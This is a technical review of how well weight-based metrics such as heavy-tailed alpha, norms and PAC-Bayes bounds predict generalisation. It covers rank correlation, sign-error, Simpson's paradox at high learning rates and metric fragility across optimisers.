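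Hu and colleagues correct for this by cutting every matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of rows to columns, pooling the blocks' eigenvalues and fitting alpha to the result. They tested the method mainly by using alpha to set learning rates and pruning rates for individual layers. In one test, they removed 80% of the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B, and the correction reduced the pruned model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 96.0 to 79.4.

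The bias probably matters more in Task 1, where the number of filters changes the shape of some matrices even within a group. In Task 2, nearly all the layers are 512 channels wide, so most matrices are square at every depth. Matrix shape is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reversal there, though recomputing alpha with the correction would test this directly.

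## Does predicting the generalisation gap help to find the model with the lowest test error?

Predicting the generalisation gap reliably identifies the model with the lowest test error only if the candidate models fit their training data about equally well. Suppose model A has a training error of 2% and a gap of 10 percentage points, so its test error is 12%. Model B has a training error of 9% and a gap of 5 points, so its test error is 14%. A metric that ranks the gaps correctly would place B above A, even though B has the higher test error. It would rank a network that gives the same answer for every photograph higher still. With ten equally common classes, that network has an error of 90% on both the training and the test data, so its gap is zero.

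Yang and colleagues point out that knowing the training errors as well does not settle the choice. A's training error is 7 points lower than B's, so A has the lower test error unless its gap exceeds B's by more than 7 points. A ranking shows that A's gap is larger, but not by how much. The choice is clear only if one model has both the lower training error and the smaller gap. Otherwise, selecting a model by its gap requires an estimate of each gap in percentage points.

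The generalisation gap and the test error are certain to rank models in the same order only if all the models have the same training error. Studies of image networks deliberately come close to this. Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a fixed loss, and Cheng and colleagues kept only networks with a small enough training loss. Language models rarely fit their training data so closely.

When models differ in training error, that error is itself informative about test error. Than and Phan found a correlation of 0.79 between the two among ImageNet networks. Their full bound, which adds a term for uncertainty, reached 0.99. The uncertainty term alone had a similarly high correlation when they computed it from the validation set, but only 0.79, about the same as training error, when they computed it from the training set.

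### The 360 translation models

Yang and colleagues tested both targets on Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained 360 of them to translate German into English, on two overlapping grids.

| Hyperparameter | Values | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (sentence pairs) | 160,000, 320,000, 640,000, 1.28 million, 2.56 million | Both |
| Learning rate | Eight values | Both |
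| Width | 256, 384, 512, 768, 1,024 | First |
| Depth (layers) | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Second |

Each grid contains 200 models, and the 40 models with the default width of 512 and the default depth of 6 layers belong to both. BLEU measures translation quality by how closely a translation matches a human one, so higher values are better. The gap is the BLEU score on the training data minus the score on the test data.

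Of the study's 28 metrics, 18 are meant to predict the gap and ten, mostly shape metrics, are meant to predict quality. Besides alpha, the shape metrics include some based on other curves, such as a truncated power law, in which the density of eigenvalues of size λ is proportional to λ^(−β) e^(−cλ). A smaller decay rate c means a heavier tail, so c should be smaller in better models. This curve often fits well where a plain power law does not, which in the researchers' experience is typical when alpha exceeds 4.

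### Three ways to compare the models

The first comparison includes only the best-tuned models. Yang and colleagues grouped the models by amount of training data, fitted a cubic curve to each group and took the curve's best point, which left five points. All six shape metrics they plotted were lower where BLEU was higher. This is encouraging for anyone who tunes models before comparing them, but the five points differ mainly in how much data the models had. Ranking them by amount of data should work just as well, without using the weights.

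In the second comparison, Yang and colleagues followed each model over 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. For each of the 360 combinations of hyperparameters, they computed Spearman's coefficient between each metric and test BLEU across epochs. The decay rate of a purely exponential curve had the highest median, followed by the decay rate c of the truncated power law. Norms generally tracked the gap but often misranked the epochs by quality. Kendall's tau gave very similar results.

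A likely reason is that the generalisation gap and the model's quality often grow together during training. Suppose a model's BLEU score rises from 25 to 35 on the training data and from 22 to 27 on the test data. The gap grows from 3 to 8 points although the translations have improved. If the weights also grow, their larger norm correctly indicates a larger gap, but it would be wrong to take it as a sign of a worse model.

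The number of epochs would be a strong baseline here, because test BLEU usually rises for most of training. Models whose test BLEU later falls are a harder test. Yang and colleagues removed dropout to make models overfit, and the decay rate c still tracked the models' BLEU scores.

The margin metrics divide by the square of the 10th percentile of the margins. This percentile stayed negative throughout training, because the vocabulary is so large that models often scored a wrong word above the right one. Squaring removes the negative sign, so when the percentile improves from −3 to −1, its inverse square rises from 0.11 to 1 and the metric wrongly indicates a worse model.

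The third comparison uses slices of the grid in which only one hyperparameter varies. Shape metrics did well when the learning rate or the amount of data varied, and several had median correlations close to 1 for the amount of data. Most also did well when width varied. The norms again correlated much better with the gap than with BLEU.

### Depth, width and the amount of data

Yang and colleagues left depth out of their rank correlations because BLEU hardly changed between 4 and 8 layers, so slices along depth provide little evidence about any metric. Even if five models differ only by random variation, Spearman's coefficient will be at least 0.8 or at most −0.8 in 13% of slices. The omission does not favour any metric, because it depends only on how little BLEU varied. But it means that these correlations provide no evidence about using a metric to choose the depth.

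Comparing models of different widths is a problem for stable rank because it grows with the size of the weight matrices. The stable rank of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. For a large square matrix of suitably scaled random numbers, the eigenvalues average 1 and the largest is about 4, so the stable rank is about a quarter of the width. Before any training, it is about 64 at a width of 256 and about 256 at a width of 1,024. A smaller stable rank is supposed to mean a better model, so the metric penalises wider models even when they translate better. Alpha should be less affected, because the bias that Hu and colleagues found depends on the ratio of rows to columns, and a square matrix stays square as the model gets wider.

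The amount of data is a problem because Jiang and colleagues divide many metrics by the square root of the number of training examples, as generalisation bounds do. Yang and colleagues report results with and without the division. It greatly improved the norms' correlations with BLEU when the amount of data varied, but most of that improvement comes from the number of examples rather than the norms. The largest training set in the study is 16 times the smallest, so after the division a constant metric would be a quarter as large on the largest set as on the smallest. Because BLEU rises with more data, even this constant would have a nearly perfect correlation with it. The division still makes sense if the aim is to predict the gap.

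Shape metrics did about as well without the division, though the amount of data may still have helped them by changing the length of training. Every model trained for 20 epochs, so with equal batch sizes a model with 16 times as much data took 16 times as many steps. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed that alpha starts high in an untrained language model and falls early in training. Alpha may therefore have declined with more data partly because those models trained for longer. Giving every model the same number of steps would separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

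### How high learning rates reverse the trend

Yang and colleagues also looked at models trained with high learning rates, 1.5 and 2.0 times the standard schedule for Transformers. When they included these models, the results showed Simpson's paradox. Better models still tended to have lower shape metrics within each group, but the trend across all the models reversed.

The invented example below shows how this can happen. Each row contains three models with increasing amounts of data.

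| Learning rate | Alpha | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6, 3.4, 3.2 | 24, 27, 30 |
| 1.0 | 3.3, 3.1, 2.9 | 25, 28, 31 |
| 2.0 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 | 5, 8, 11 |

Alpha ranks the models within each row perfectly. In the first two rows combined, it orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, so tau is 0.73. Including the third row adds three correctly ordered pairs within that row and 18 wrongly ordered pairs between it and the other rows, which lowers tau to −0.11.

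If a quarter of the models in a large collection are badly trained and a metric ranks all of them above every well-trained model, it orders 37.5% of all pairs wrongly. Its tau over the remaining pairs must then exceed 0.6 for the pooled tau to be positive. Badly trained models can also raise the pooled tau, if the metric ranks them below the well-trained ones.

Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a change their theory predicts at an alpha of 2, where the weight matrices enter a different statistical class. Martin and Hinrichs interpret an alpha below 2 as a sign of overfitting, and say that defects such as rank collapse can make alpha smaller than expected. On this account, a lower alpha is better only down to about 2. However, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a study of networks that lose their ability to generalise late in training, acknowledges that models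 with an alpha near 2 may generalise poorly and that some very well-trained models have layers with a much larger alpha.

### Is it legitimate to leave out badly trained models?

Yang and colleagues write that one often has to avoid biasing the results with poorly trained models, because Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization is a theory of state-of-the-art models. Leaving out poorly trained models suits somebody choosing a published model to download, since its developers have probably tuned it, but somebody searching over learning rates needs the metric to rule out the bad ones.

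Excluding models from a comparison is fair if the people who will use the metric can exclude them too. Somebody who has only the weights cannot discard models with low BLEU scores, because computing BLEU requires test data. A researcher who discards such models until the trend has the predicted sign has chosen the result. Yang and colleagues note that, in their first comparison, one could make a shape metric anti-correlate with BLEU by taking a less well-trained model from some of the groups.

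Rules that do not use test results avoid this problem. A researcher could set a maximum learning rate in advance, or drop every model whose alpha is below 2. Cheng and colleagues' rule of keeping only models with a small training loss also avoids it, if the training data are available. But the models that remain have nearly equal training errors, so a researcher cannot tell from them whether a metric for the gap would find the best model when training errors differ.

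Reporting results with and without the excluded models is also useful. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* for small networks that predict properties of molecules and proteins. They chose among 48 networks at a time, using a metric that measures the size of a network's activations. On one task, predicting properties of variants of the enzyme amylase, the network they chose with the metric had a lower test error than the one they chose with the validation set in all 20 repetitions.

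The metric's apparent advantage was no longer statistically significant after Nagarsekar and colleagues removed collapsed networks, in which so many units were inactive that the predictions were almost constant. In the metric's typical choice, 99.8% of the units were inactive. A constant prediction was hard to beat because the test proteins differed systematically from the training proteins. On another protein task, combining the metric with validation results led to significantly worse choices, whether or not they removed collapsed networks.

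The molecular tasks are a more ordinary example of the difference between predicting the gap and finding the lowest test error. After Nagarsekar and colleagues allowed for architecture and learning rate, the metric's correlation with the gap was between about 0.16 and 0.35. But in formal tests on two of the molecular tasks, networks chosen using the metric were not significantly better than those chosen using the validation set.

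### Why not reverse the sign?

Norms predicted BLEU during training in the wrong direction so often that reversing their sign would have produced good predictions. Yang and colleagues warn against reversing signs because norms correlate strongly in the other direction in the collections of Jiang and colleagues and of Dziugaite and colleagues.

The difference between gap and test error helps to explain why the sign changes. Among models with equal training errors, a norm that ranks gaps correctly also ranks test errors correctly, and reversing it would select the worst model. But if the models that fit their training data better have larger gaps and still make fewer test errors, as A does compared with B, the norm ranks their test errors backwards. The right sign therefore depends on how the training errors vary among the candidates, which someone who has only the weights does not know.

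Yang and colleagues consider a theory incomplete if its metric sometimes moves the wrong way. Shape metrics changed direction when the collection included high learning rates, and Wilson and colleagues found that alpha had the wrong sign among published image networks, which are not badly trained. By the same standard, Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization is also incomplete, unless its proponents can specify in advance which models it covers.

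### Published language models

Yang and colleagues also applied the metrics to 51 published Transformers. These were eight families, such as GPT-2 and T5, with three to five models each, and a grid of 24 small BERT models, four of which also belong to the BERT family. They tested how well each metric ranked the models by size, assuming that larger models in a family are better. Shape metrics did better than norms on average, but no metric correlated particularly strongly with size. Parameter count would have ranked every family perfectly if larger values counted as better. Choosing a model at random from each family would find the best one about 27% of the time.

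Two metrics from the same family can show opposite trends, as they did for depth in the grid of small BERT models. The decay rate c of the truncated power law correctly favoured wider models but wrongly favoured shallower ones. The misfit of the same curve correctly favoured both wider and deeper models.

Newer tests also rely heavily on differences in model size. Wilson and colleagues computed their free energy, a metric based on the last layer's eigenvalues, for six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and six Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 397 billion. Spearman's coefficient, signed so that positive values match the predicted direction, was 0.66 for Pythia on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and 0.77 for Qwen3.5 on the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. A random ordering of six models would score at least this high about 9% and 5% of the time,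 respectively. The models in each family differ mainly in size, so parameter count would probably rank them at least as well.

During training, the free energy tracked the test loss of two Pythia models much more closely, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.97. But when it was computed from the query and key matrices, which determine which words the model attends to, it correlated strongly in the wrong direction in most layers of the largest Pythia model.

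Mason-Williams and colleagues report less favourable results for alpha. The average alpha is 3.87 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 4.01 for GPT-2 Large, although the larger model predicts text much better (perplexity 19 versus 30). The difference in alpha is within the noise, so the metric fails to distinguish the two models. They also replaced individual layers with random weights. Across these altered models, tau between the layer's alpha and performance was −0.03 for the smaller model and −0.09 for the larger one, so alpha was almost unrelated to the damage. This is a harsh test, because nobody chooses between a trained model and one with a randomised layer, but it shows that alpha does not identify which layers the model needs.

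The largest recent study uses alpha in a different way. Zhang and colleagues computed alpha for seven types of weight matrix in every layer of 499 open language models. To predict a model's benchmark scores, they took the three models whose alphas were most similar to its own and averaged their known scores, giving closer matches more weight. The average error was 1.95 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The models' scores on that test ranged from 23 to 71.

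This success does not show that a lower alpha means a better model, because the method never uses that rule. The paper describes layers with a large alpha as over-trained, while Hu and colleagues describe them as undertrained, and the method would work equally well either way. It works partly by detecting which models are related. In a separate test, the same patterns were used to identify which of eight base models each of 128 derived models came from, with 98% accuracy, and models with a common ancestor often have similar scores. Ancestry is probably not the whole explanation, since the predicted rankings also correlated significantly with the true ones in seven of eight tests within a single Llama family. But the method needs benchmark scores for similar models, so it cannot replace testing altogether.

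Some developers already use alpha to help choose among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers of this Polish language model monitored alpha while training it on preferences between answers, and this informed their training adjustments and model selection. However, Zhang and colleagues found that training after the initial pre-training changes alpha very little. For example, other developers built Tulu 3 from Llama 3.1, and the two models have nearly identical eigenvalue distributions and an alpha of about 2.85. Because alpha hardly changes at this stage, it may be a poor guide to which checkpoint is best.

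For language models, even the test loss may be the wrong target. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to do a simple sum after examples whose answers ran 1, 2, 3. A checkpoint could either do the sum or just continue the sequence. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training text, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while the training loss and ordinary benchmark results looked stable. Such differences can persist after further training. When Wen and colleagues trained two later checkpoints on mathematics, the one that had done better on their tests scored 36% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the other scored 30%.

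## Can a good average hide cases where the metric always fails?

A metric can order most pairs of networks correctly and still be wrong every time somebody makes one particular change, such as adding layers at a high learning rate. The granulated coefficient Ψ averages tau over many slices, so a few complete failures barely lower it. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that an average is the wrong summary because a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest part. They trained 10,000 networks to look for failures and found at least one complete failure for each of 24 metrics.

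### Sign-error

A configuration is a full set of hyperparameter values. To compute a sign-error, take two configurations that differ in a single hyperparameter, for instance 2 layers and 4 layers at the same learning rate, and train ten networks of each with different random seeds. Pairing every 2-layer network with every 4-layer network gives 100 pairs. The sign-error is the share of these pairs that the metric orders wrongly, with ties counted as half:

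SE = ½ E[1 − sgn(G′ − G) × sgn(C′ − C)].

Here G and G′ are the generalisation gaps of the two networks, C and C′ are their metric values, and E is the average over the seeds. The function sgn gives 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A metric that is always right has a sign-error of 0, a coin flip has 0.5, and a metric that is always wrong has 1.

Over the same pairs, the sign-error equals (1 − τ)/2, so the average sign-error over many comparisons is roughly (1 − Ψ)/2. The match is not exact because Ψ gives every hyperparameter equal weight, regardless of how many comparisons each one has. The Ψ of 0.516 that Jiang and colleagues reported for their best sharpness metric corresponds to an average sign-error of about 24%. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any comparison tested.

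The invented example below shows how the average and the worst case can differ. Each row compares 2 layers with 4 layers at one learning rate.

| Learning rate | Sign-error, metric P | Sign-error, metric Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.003 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.005 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 100% |
| Average | 20% | 20% |
| Worst case | 20% | 100% |

Both metrics have an average tau of 0.6, but anyone who uses metric Q to choose a depth at a learning rate of 0.01 will pick the worse network every time.

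The conditional mutual information score of Jiang and colleagues also uses an extreme value, the lowest score over several sets of hyperparameters. One of the paper's reviewers thought the two methods extremely close. Dziugaite and colleagues reply that the older score averages over all values of the hyperparameters in each set, so the average can still hide a failure at a single learning rate.

### The 10,000 networks

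The study used Network-in-Network models, like the 2019 study, and varied five hyperparameters.

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.0016, 0.0032, 0.0063, 0.01 |
| Depth (blocks of three convolutional layers) | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Width (filters per layer) | 200, 250, 300, 350, 400 |
| Training examples | 6,250, 12,500, 25,000, 50,000 |
| Data set | CIFAR-10, SVHN |

These values form 1,000 configurations, and Dziugaite and colleagues trained each with ten seeds. Training stopped at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01. They dropped 300 networks that did not reach this loss or a training accuracy above 99%, so the generalisation gap and the test error are almost interchangeable for the remaining networks.

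The grid contains 8,000 pairs of configurations that differ in one hyperparameter, and each supplies 100 pairs of networks, for a total of 800,000. The study reports 1.6 million ranking evaluations, apparently because it counts every comparison in both directions. This double counting doesn't affect the sign-errors.

Dziugaite and colleagues found that no metric had a better robust sign-error than a coin flip. All 24 had a robust sign-error of 1, which means that each wrongly predicted the effect of at least one change to a single hyperparameter, whatever the random seeds. Some metrics still had low sign-errors in most comparisons, and the results differed greatly between hyperparameters.

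### Where the metrics failed

Most metrics correctly predicted that networks trained on more data have a smaller generalisation gap. But the study divides every metric by the square root of the number of training examples, so even a constant would make the same prediction. This division may be why the parameter count did so well in the version that Dziugaite and colleagues submitted for review. A reviewer lists it as the best metric on average, although it does not change with the learning rate.

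The division can still fail because the norms of the weights can grow with the amount of data. For some metrics based on Frobenius norms, this growth outweighed the division, and the metrics wrongly predicted a larger gap. These failures occurred mostly in shallow, narrow networks, such as those with 2 blocks and 200 filters. An earlier study found the same problem only through a purpose-built analysis, whereas here it appeared directly in the list of worst cases. The average sign-errors for training-set size were usually low and could easily have hidden it.

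The effect of depth was much harder to predict. Many metrics failed in most of the depth comparisons, not just the worst one. On CIFAR-10, no metric did much better than chance on average. Jiang and colleagues had found metrics that predicted the effect of depth well on the same data set, but most of their networks used dropout, and their networks' depths ranged from 2 to 8 blocks. For width, every metric had a robust sign-error close to 1. Norm-based metrics did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

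Dziugaite and colleagues then traced the failures by splitting the comparisons into smaller groups. One PAC-Bayes metric measures how much random noise the weights tolerate when noise is added in proportion to each weight's size. It did well when depth changed from 3 to 4 blocks, had mixed results from 3 to 6 and failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

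On SVHN alone, every metric still failed completely in at least one comparison, but many had sign-errors near zero in 90% of comparisons. The path norm predicted every change of depth correctly. Another PAC-Bayes metric, which combines the norm of the weights with their tolerance of noise, had a sign-error above 1% in only ten depth comparisons, all involving networks with 350 or 400 filters, a learning rate of 0.001 or 0.0016 and only 6,250 training examples. It also had a sign-error above 1% in 16 width comparisons, all between networks with 2 blocks, learning rates of at least 0.0032 and fewer than 50,000 training examples.

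Such a description is more useful than the robust sign-error itself, because theorists get a specific case to explain and users learn where to avoid the metric. But Dziugaite and colleagues found these conditions by searching through the results, so someone would need to test new networks to confirm that the metric fails there and works elsewhere.

### When the difference is only noise

A sign-error is meaningful only if one configuration really generalises better than the other. Doubling the width from 200 to 400 filters hardly changed the test error, because even the narrowest networks had far more parameters than they needed. When two networks are almost equally good, which one appears better can depend on the choice of test images, and no metric can predict that.

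Dziugaite and colleagues therefore gave each pair of networks a weight that depends on Δ, the difference between their measured gaps:

w = max(0, (1 − 2e^(−mΔ²/2))² − 0.5),

where m is the number of test images. The squared term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its true value. It is a lower bound on the probability that the measured order is the true one. (The bracket is negative when Δ is very small and must then count as zero. Otherwise, squaring it would give the full weight to networks with equal test errors.)

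With 10,000 test images, a pair counts only if its gaps differ by about 2 percentage points or more. The weight is 0.03 for a difference of 2 points, 0.33 for 2.5 points and 0.46 for 3 points, and never exceeds 0.5. The sign-error of a comparison is the weighted average over its 100 pairs.

Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which too few pairs counted, requiring an effective sample size of at least 12. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each pair. It equals the number of pairs when all weights are equal and is smaller when a few pairs carry most of the weight. Of the 4,000 width comparisons, 328 (8.2%) remained.

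Including the other 3,672 comparisons would have made an excellent metric and a terrible one look almost equally useless, because the order in those comparisons is close to random. Suppose a metric has a sign-error of 10% in the 328 clear comparisons. Its sign-error in the others would be about 50%, so its average over all 4,000 would be 47%, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.07. A metric that got every clear comparison wrong would average 54%, which corresponds to a tau of about −0.08.

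Jiang and colleagues did not filter their comparisons in this way, which may be one reason their coefficients for width were low. When Dziugaite and colleagues repeated their own analysis without the filter, the mean sign-error of many metrics rose but the maxima did not change noticeably, so neither noise nor the filter explains the complete failures.

But the filter is strict. If two networks each have an error rate of about 20%, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of less than 0.6 points. A difference of 1.5 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the filter gives it no weight. Many of the 3,672 discarded comparisons may involve small but real differences that practitioners care about. The remaining comparisons can also rest on little data, since three networks of one configuration and four of the other are enough to form twelve pairs.

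### How harsh is the worst case?

In the anonymous reviews published by the conference, the main dispute about the paper by Dziugaite and colleagues was over its use of the worst case. One reviewer found the criterion reasonable but "only poetically justified" by the remark about a theory's weakest link. Another pointed out that the maximum depends on which configurations the researchers include, and that the results would probably differ if the grid had only two widths. A third asked why the experiments didn't cover a broader range of widths, which could have produced larger differences in test error.

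The robust sign-error also depends on the number of comparisons. If a metric has a 1% chance of failing completely in each of 500 independent comparisons, it has a 99.3% chance of failing completely at least once and getting a robust sign-error of 1. A metric that fails completely in half of them gets the same score. All 24 metrics in the study scored 1, so the score could not be used to tell which was best. A metric with the same value for every network would have scored 0.5, which is better than all 24, because ties count as half an error.

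Noise can make a maximum look worse than it is. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied measures of how unequally a model performs for different groups of people, such as the difference between the best and the worst group. These measures overstate the true inequality on average, because random error pushes the extremes apart. In a simulation that divided 5,000 people into groups, the overstatement grew as the groups became smaller. The problem would be extreme in a grid with one network per configuration, because each comparison would consist of a single pair, and one unlucky pair would give a metric the worst possible score. With ten seeds per configuration, a sign-error of 1 is much less likely to occur by chance.

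The result also depends on how much is averaged before taking the maximum. Dziugaite and colleagues tried grouping all comparisons with the same change, for instance every change from 2 to 3 blocks, whatever the width, learning rate and training data, and taking the worst group average. Some metrics, including the path norm divided by the margin, then had a worst case far below 1. The researchers prefer the finer comparisons because averaging over the other hyperparameters hides failures. But their own sign-error already averages over seeds, so the choice depends on which conditions a theory ought to distinguish, which the data alone cannot settle.

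A percentile is a compromise between the average and the worst case. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) propose using one in a related problem, training a model to work under new conditions, for example to recognise animals in pictures from a new wildlife camera. They argue that models optimised for the average can do badly in many conditions, while models optimised for the worst case are too conservative. Their method minimises a chosen percentile of the error across conditions, so that the error under a new condition stays at or below that value with a known probability. This requires the new conditions to come from the same distribution as the old ones.

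Dziugaite and colleagues report the mean and the 90th percentile alongside the maximum. A 90th percentile of 5% means that the sign-error is at most 5% in 90% of comparisons. It doesn't show whether a particular user's comparison is among the other 10%, so percentiles are most helpful with a description of where the failures occur.

### Explaining and selecting

The worst case is a suitable test for someone trying to explain generalisation, provided they state the range of conditions in advance. If a theory attributes good generalisation to small norms in all networks of a certain kind, one reproducible counterexample within that range shows that the theory is wrong or incomplete, however well the norms predict generalisation on average. Dziugaite and colleagues say that useful theories must have a limited scope, and they do not demand success under every imaginable condition. One defence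 of using the maximum is that changing the range of widths changes the claim under test, so a different result is unsurprising.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove a related limit on estimates of a model's true error that use only the training data, the learned model and the set of functions it could have learned. If the training set has at most half as many examples as the VC dimension, any such estimate is wrong by about 12.5 percentage points or more for roughly half of the combinations of learning algorithm and data distribution in their construction. They conclude that anyone who proposes a bound should state the data distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. The theorem is about estimating the size of the error and does not rule out a metric that always ranks models correctly. Gastpar and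 colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may interpret the theorem differently.

Someone selecting a model needs an average over only the comparisons they will actually make. In the invented example, a team that never uses a learning rate above 0.005 should choose metric Q, which has no errors in that range. The study's overall figures include many comparisons that are irrelevant to selection. Nobody chooses between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and people normally train on all the data they have, so they rarely need help choosing the training set size, the hyperparameter on which the metrics did best. Nakai and colleagues used the same sign-error and noise weights for networks tested on corrupted images, and also found large differences between hyperparameters. Many metrics were near or below chance for the learning rate but more reliable for weight decay.

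The worst case still matters for selection when a team makes the same choice repeatedly. If the team always trains at a learning rate of 0.01, where metric Q fails, the failures will never average out.

Like Ψ, the robust sign-error does not test whether a metric can balance two changes against each other. As Zhang and Louis note, the large comparisons often check only the sign of a change. The invented metric for depth and width would have a robust sign-error of 0, even though it ranked the networks within the budget in reverse order.

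Dziugaite and colleagues ran a second test that is closer to model selection. For each metric, they fitted a single straight line to predict the generalisation gap from the metric's value, choosing the line with the smallest worst-case error over all 1,000 configurations. Many metrics beat a baseline that predicts the same gap for every network, and PAC-Bayes metrics based on flatness and metrics based on the path norm were among the best. Here the worst case distinguished the metrics better than the average did, because the error is measured in percentage points and does not jump to its maximum at the first failure. But the lines were fitted to the same networks they were tested on, so the results show how well a metric could predict the gap once the right line is known. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues have published every network's hyperparameters, metric values and generalisation error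 in the code repository *robust generalization measures*, so other researchers can fit the lines on some configurations and test them on the rest.

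## What if a training change moves the metric but not the test error?

Rank correlation can then either miss the change or exaggerate it. Within a slice where only that change varies, the models have nearly equal test errors, so their order by test error is almost random. The metric matches that order about half the time, however large its jump. In a pooled correlation over a grid with two optimisers, the same jump can determine how the metric orders more than half the pairs of models.

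Zhang and Louis call a metric fragile if a small change to training greatly alters its value or reverses its trend while the test error barely changes. They argue that this is common.

### The path norm of a ResNet-50

Their main example is the path norm of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They trained the network on 100 to 50,000 pictures and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

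| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm with little data | Trend as data increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | About 100,000 | Falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | About 0.1 | Changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | Falls about 10,000-fold |

The test error hardly differs between the three cases. Zhang and Louis divide the path norm by the square root of the number of training examples, but that alone would lower it only 22-fold over this range.

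The contrast is just as large on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 10,000 training images, training with SGD gave a path norm of 2,980 and a test error of 2.2%, while training with Adam gave a path norm of 0.17 and a test error of 1.6%. Zhang and Louis then shuffled the pixels of the training images in one random order and those of the test images in another, so that nothing learned from one set could help with the other. The SGD network's test error rose to 46%, but its path norm fell to 117.

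### Drift, noisy labels and harder data

Some metrics keep changing after the network has labelled every training image correctly. On FashionMNIST, the network reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 epochs with SGD, and its path norm then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, it took about 114 epochs, and the path norm was still rising afterwards. A likely reason is that a network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by making its scores larger, without changing any predicted label. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies this growth. Stopping every network at the same loss, as Jiang and colleagues did, limits the drift.

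Zhang and Louis also corrupted a growing share of the training labels, which raises the test error. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as more labels were corrupted. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose with the share of corrupted labels. With Adam, a tenfold change in the learning rate also reversed the trend.

A PAC-Bayes metric that combines the norm of the weights with their tolerance of noise was less sensitive to such choices. However, it had nearly the same value for networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder and the test errors differed clearly. This is a serious flaw if the metric is meant to explain generalisation, but it matters less for selecting a model for a single task.

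### An instability score

To measure fragility, Zhang and Louis take all pairs of networks whose test errors differ by at most a set amount, such as 1 percentage point. Their score is

CMS = median of |ln C − ln C′|,

where C and C′ are the metric's values for the two networks. CMS stands for conditional measure spread. A score of 0.69 means that the metric typically differs by a factor of two between networks that are about equally good.

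They computed it for three architectures on both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of the six combinations, they trained 224 networks, using seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. The table gives the median over the combinations.

| Metric | Score | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise scaled to each weight | 0.08 | 1.1 |
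| Inverse margin | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes, original version | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| Frobenius distance from the initial weights | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | About 10²⁸ |

A second score, the excess CMS, measures how much of the spread comes from hyperparameters. It is the median for pairs with different hyperparameters minus the median for pairs that differ only in their random seed. For the path norm it is also about 1.07, so very little of the spread comes from seeds.

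Unlike tau, the score can change when a metric is transformed in a way that keeps its values in the same order, although multiplying the metric by a constant has no effect. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms scores 53.8. Taking the 50th root of the product would cut the score to about 1.1 without changing the networks' order. The score therefore measures how large the jumps are, and a researcher interested in rankings would do better to compute it from each network's rank.

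A low score also does not prove that a metric is good. The parameter count is perfectly stable because training does not change it, and Zhang and Louis describe stability as necessary but not sufficient.

### Two schedules that produce the same network

Networks with equal test errors may make different predictions, so a change in the metric could reflect a real difference between them. Zhang and Louis rule this out with a mathematical result that extends Li and Arora's *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* (2019). The result applies to scale-invariant networks, in which normalisation layers cancel the overall size of the weights, so multiplying all the weights by a positive number c leaves every prediction unchanged.

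The simplest version, for SGD without momentum, works as follows:

1. If the weights are c times as large, the gradient points in the same direction but is only 1/c times as large.
2. Suppose we also multiply the learning rate by c². The step is then c² × 1/c = c times as large as before, so the new weights are again exactly c times the original ones.
3. Ordinary weight decay multiplies the weights by ρ = 1 − λη in every step, where λ is the strength of the decay and η the learning rate.
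4. We can leave out the decay if we start with a learning rate of η/ρ and divide it by ρ² after every step. After t steps, the weights are 1/ρᵗ times as large as they would be with decay, but the two networks have made identical predictions all along.

Li and Arora proved a similar result with momentum and tested it on a 32-layer ResNet. They replaced weight decay with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and grows by a factor of 1.481 each epoch. With this schedule, the learning rate exceeds 250 after 20 epochs, and the weights are about 50 times as large as in the ordinary run.

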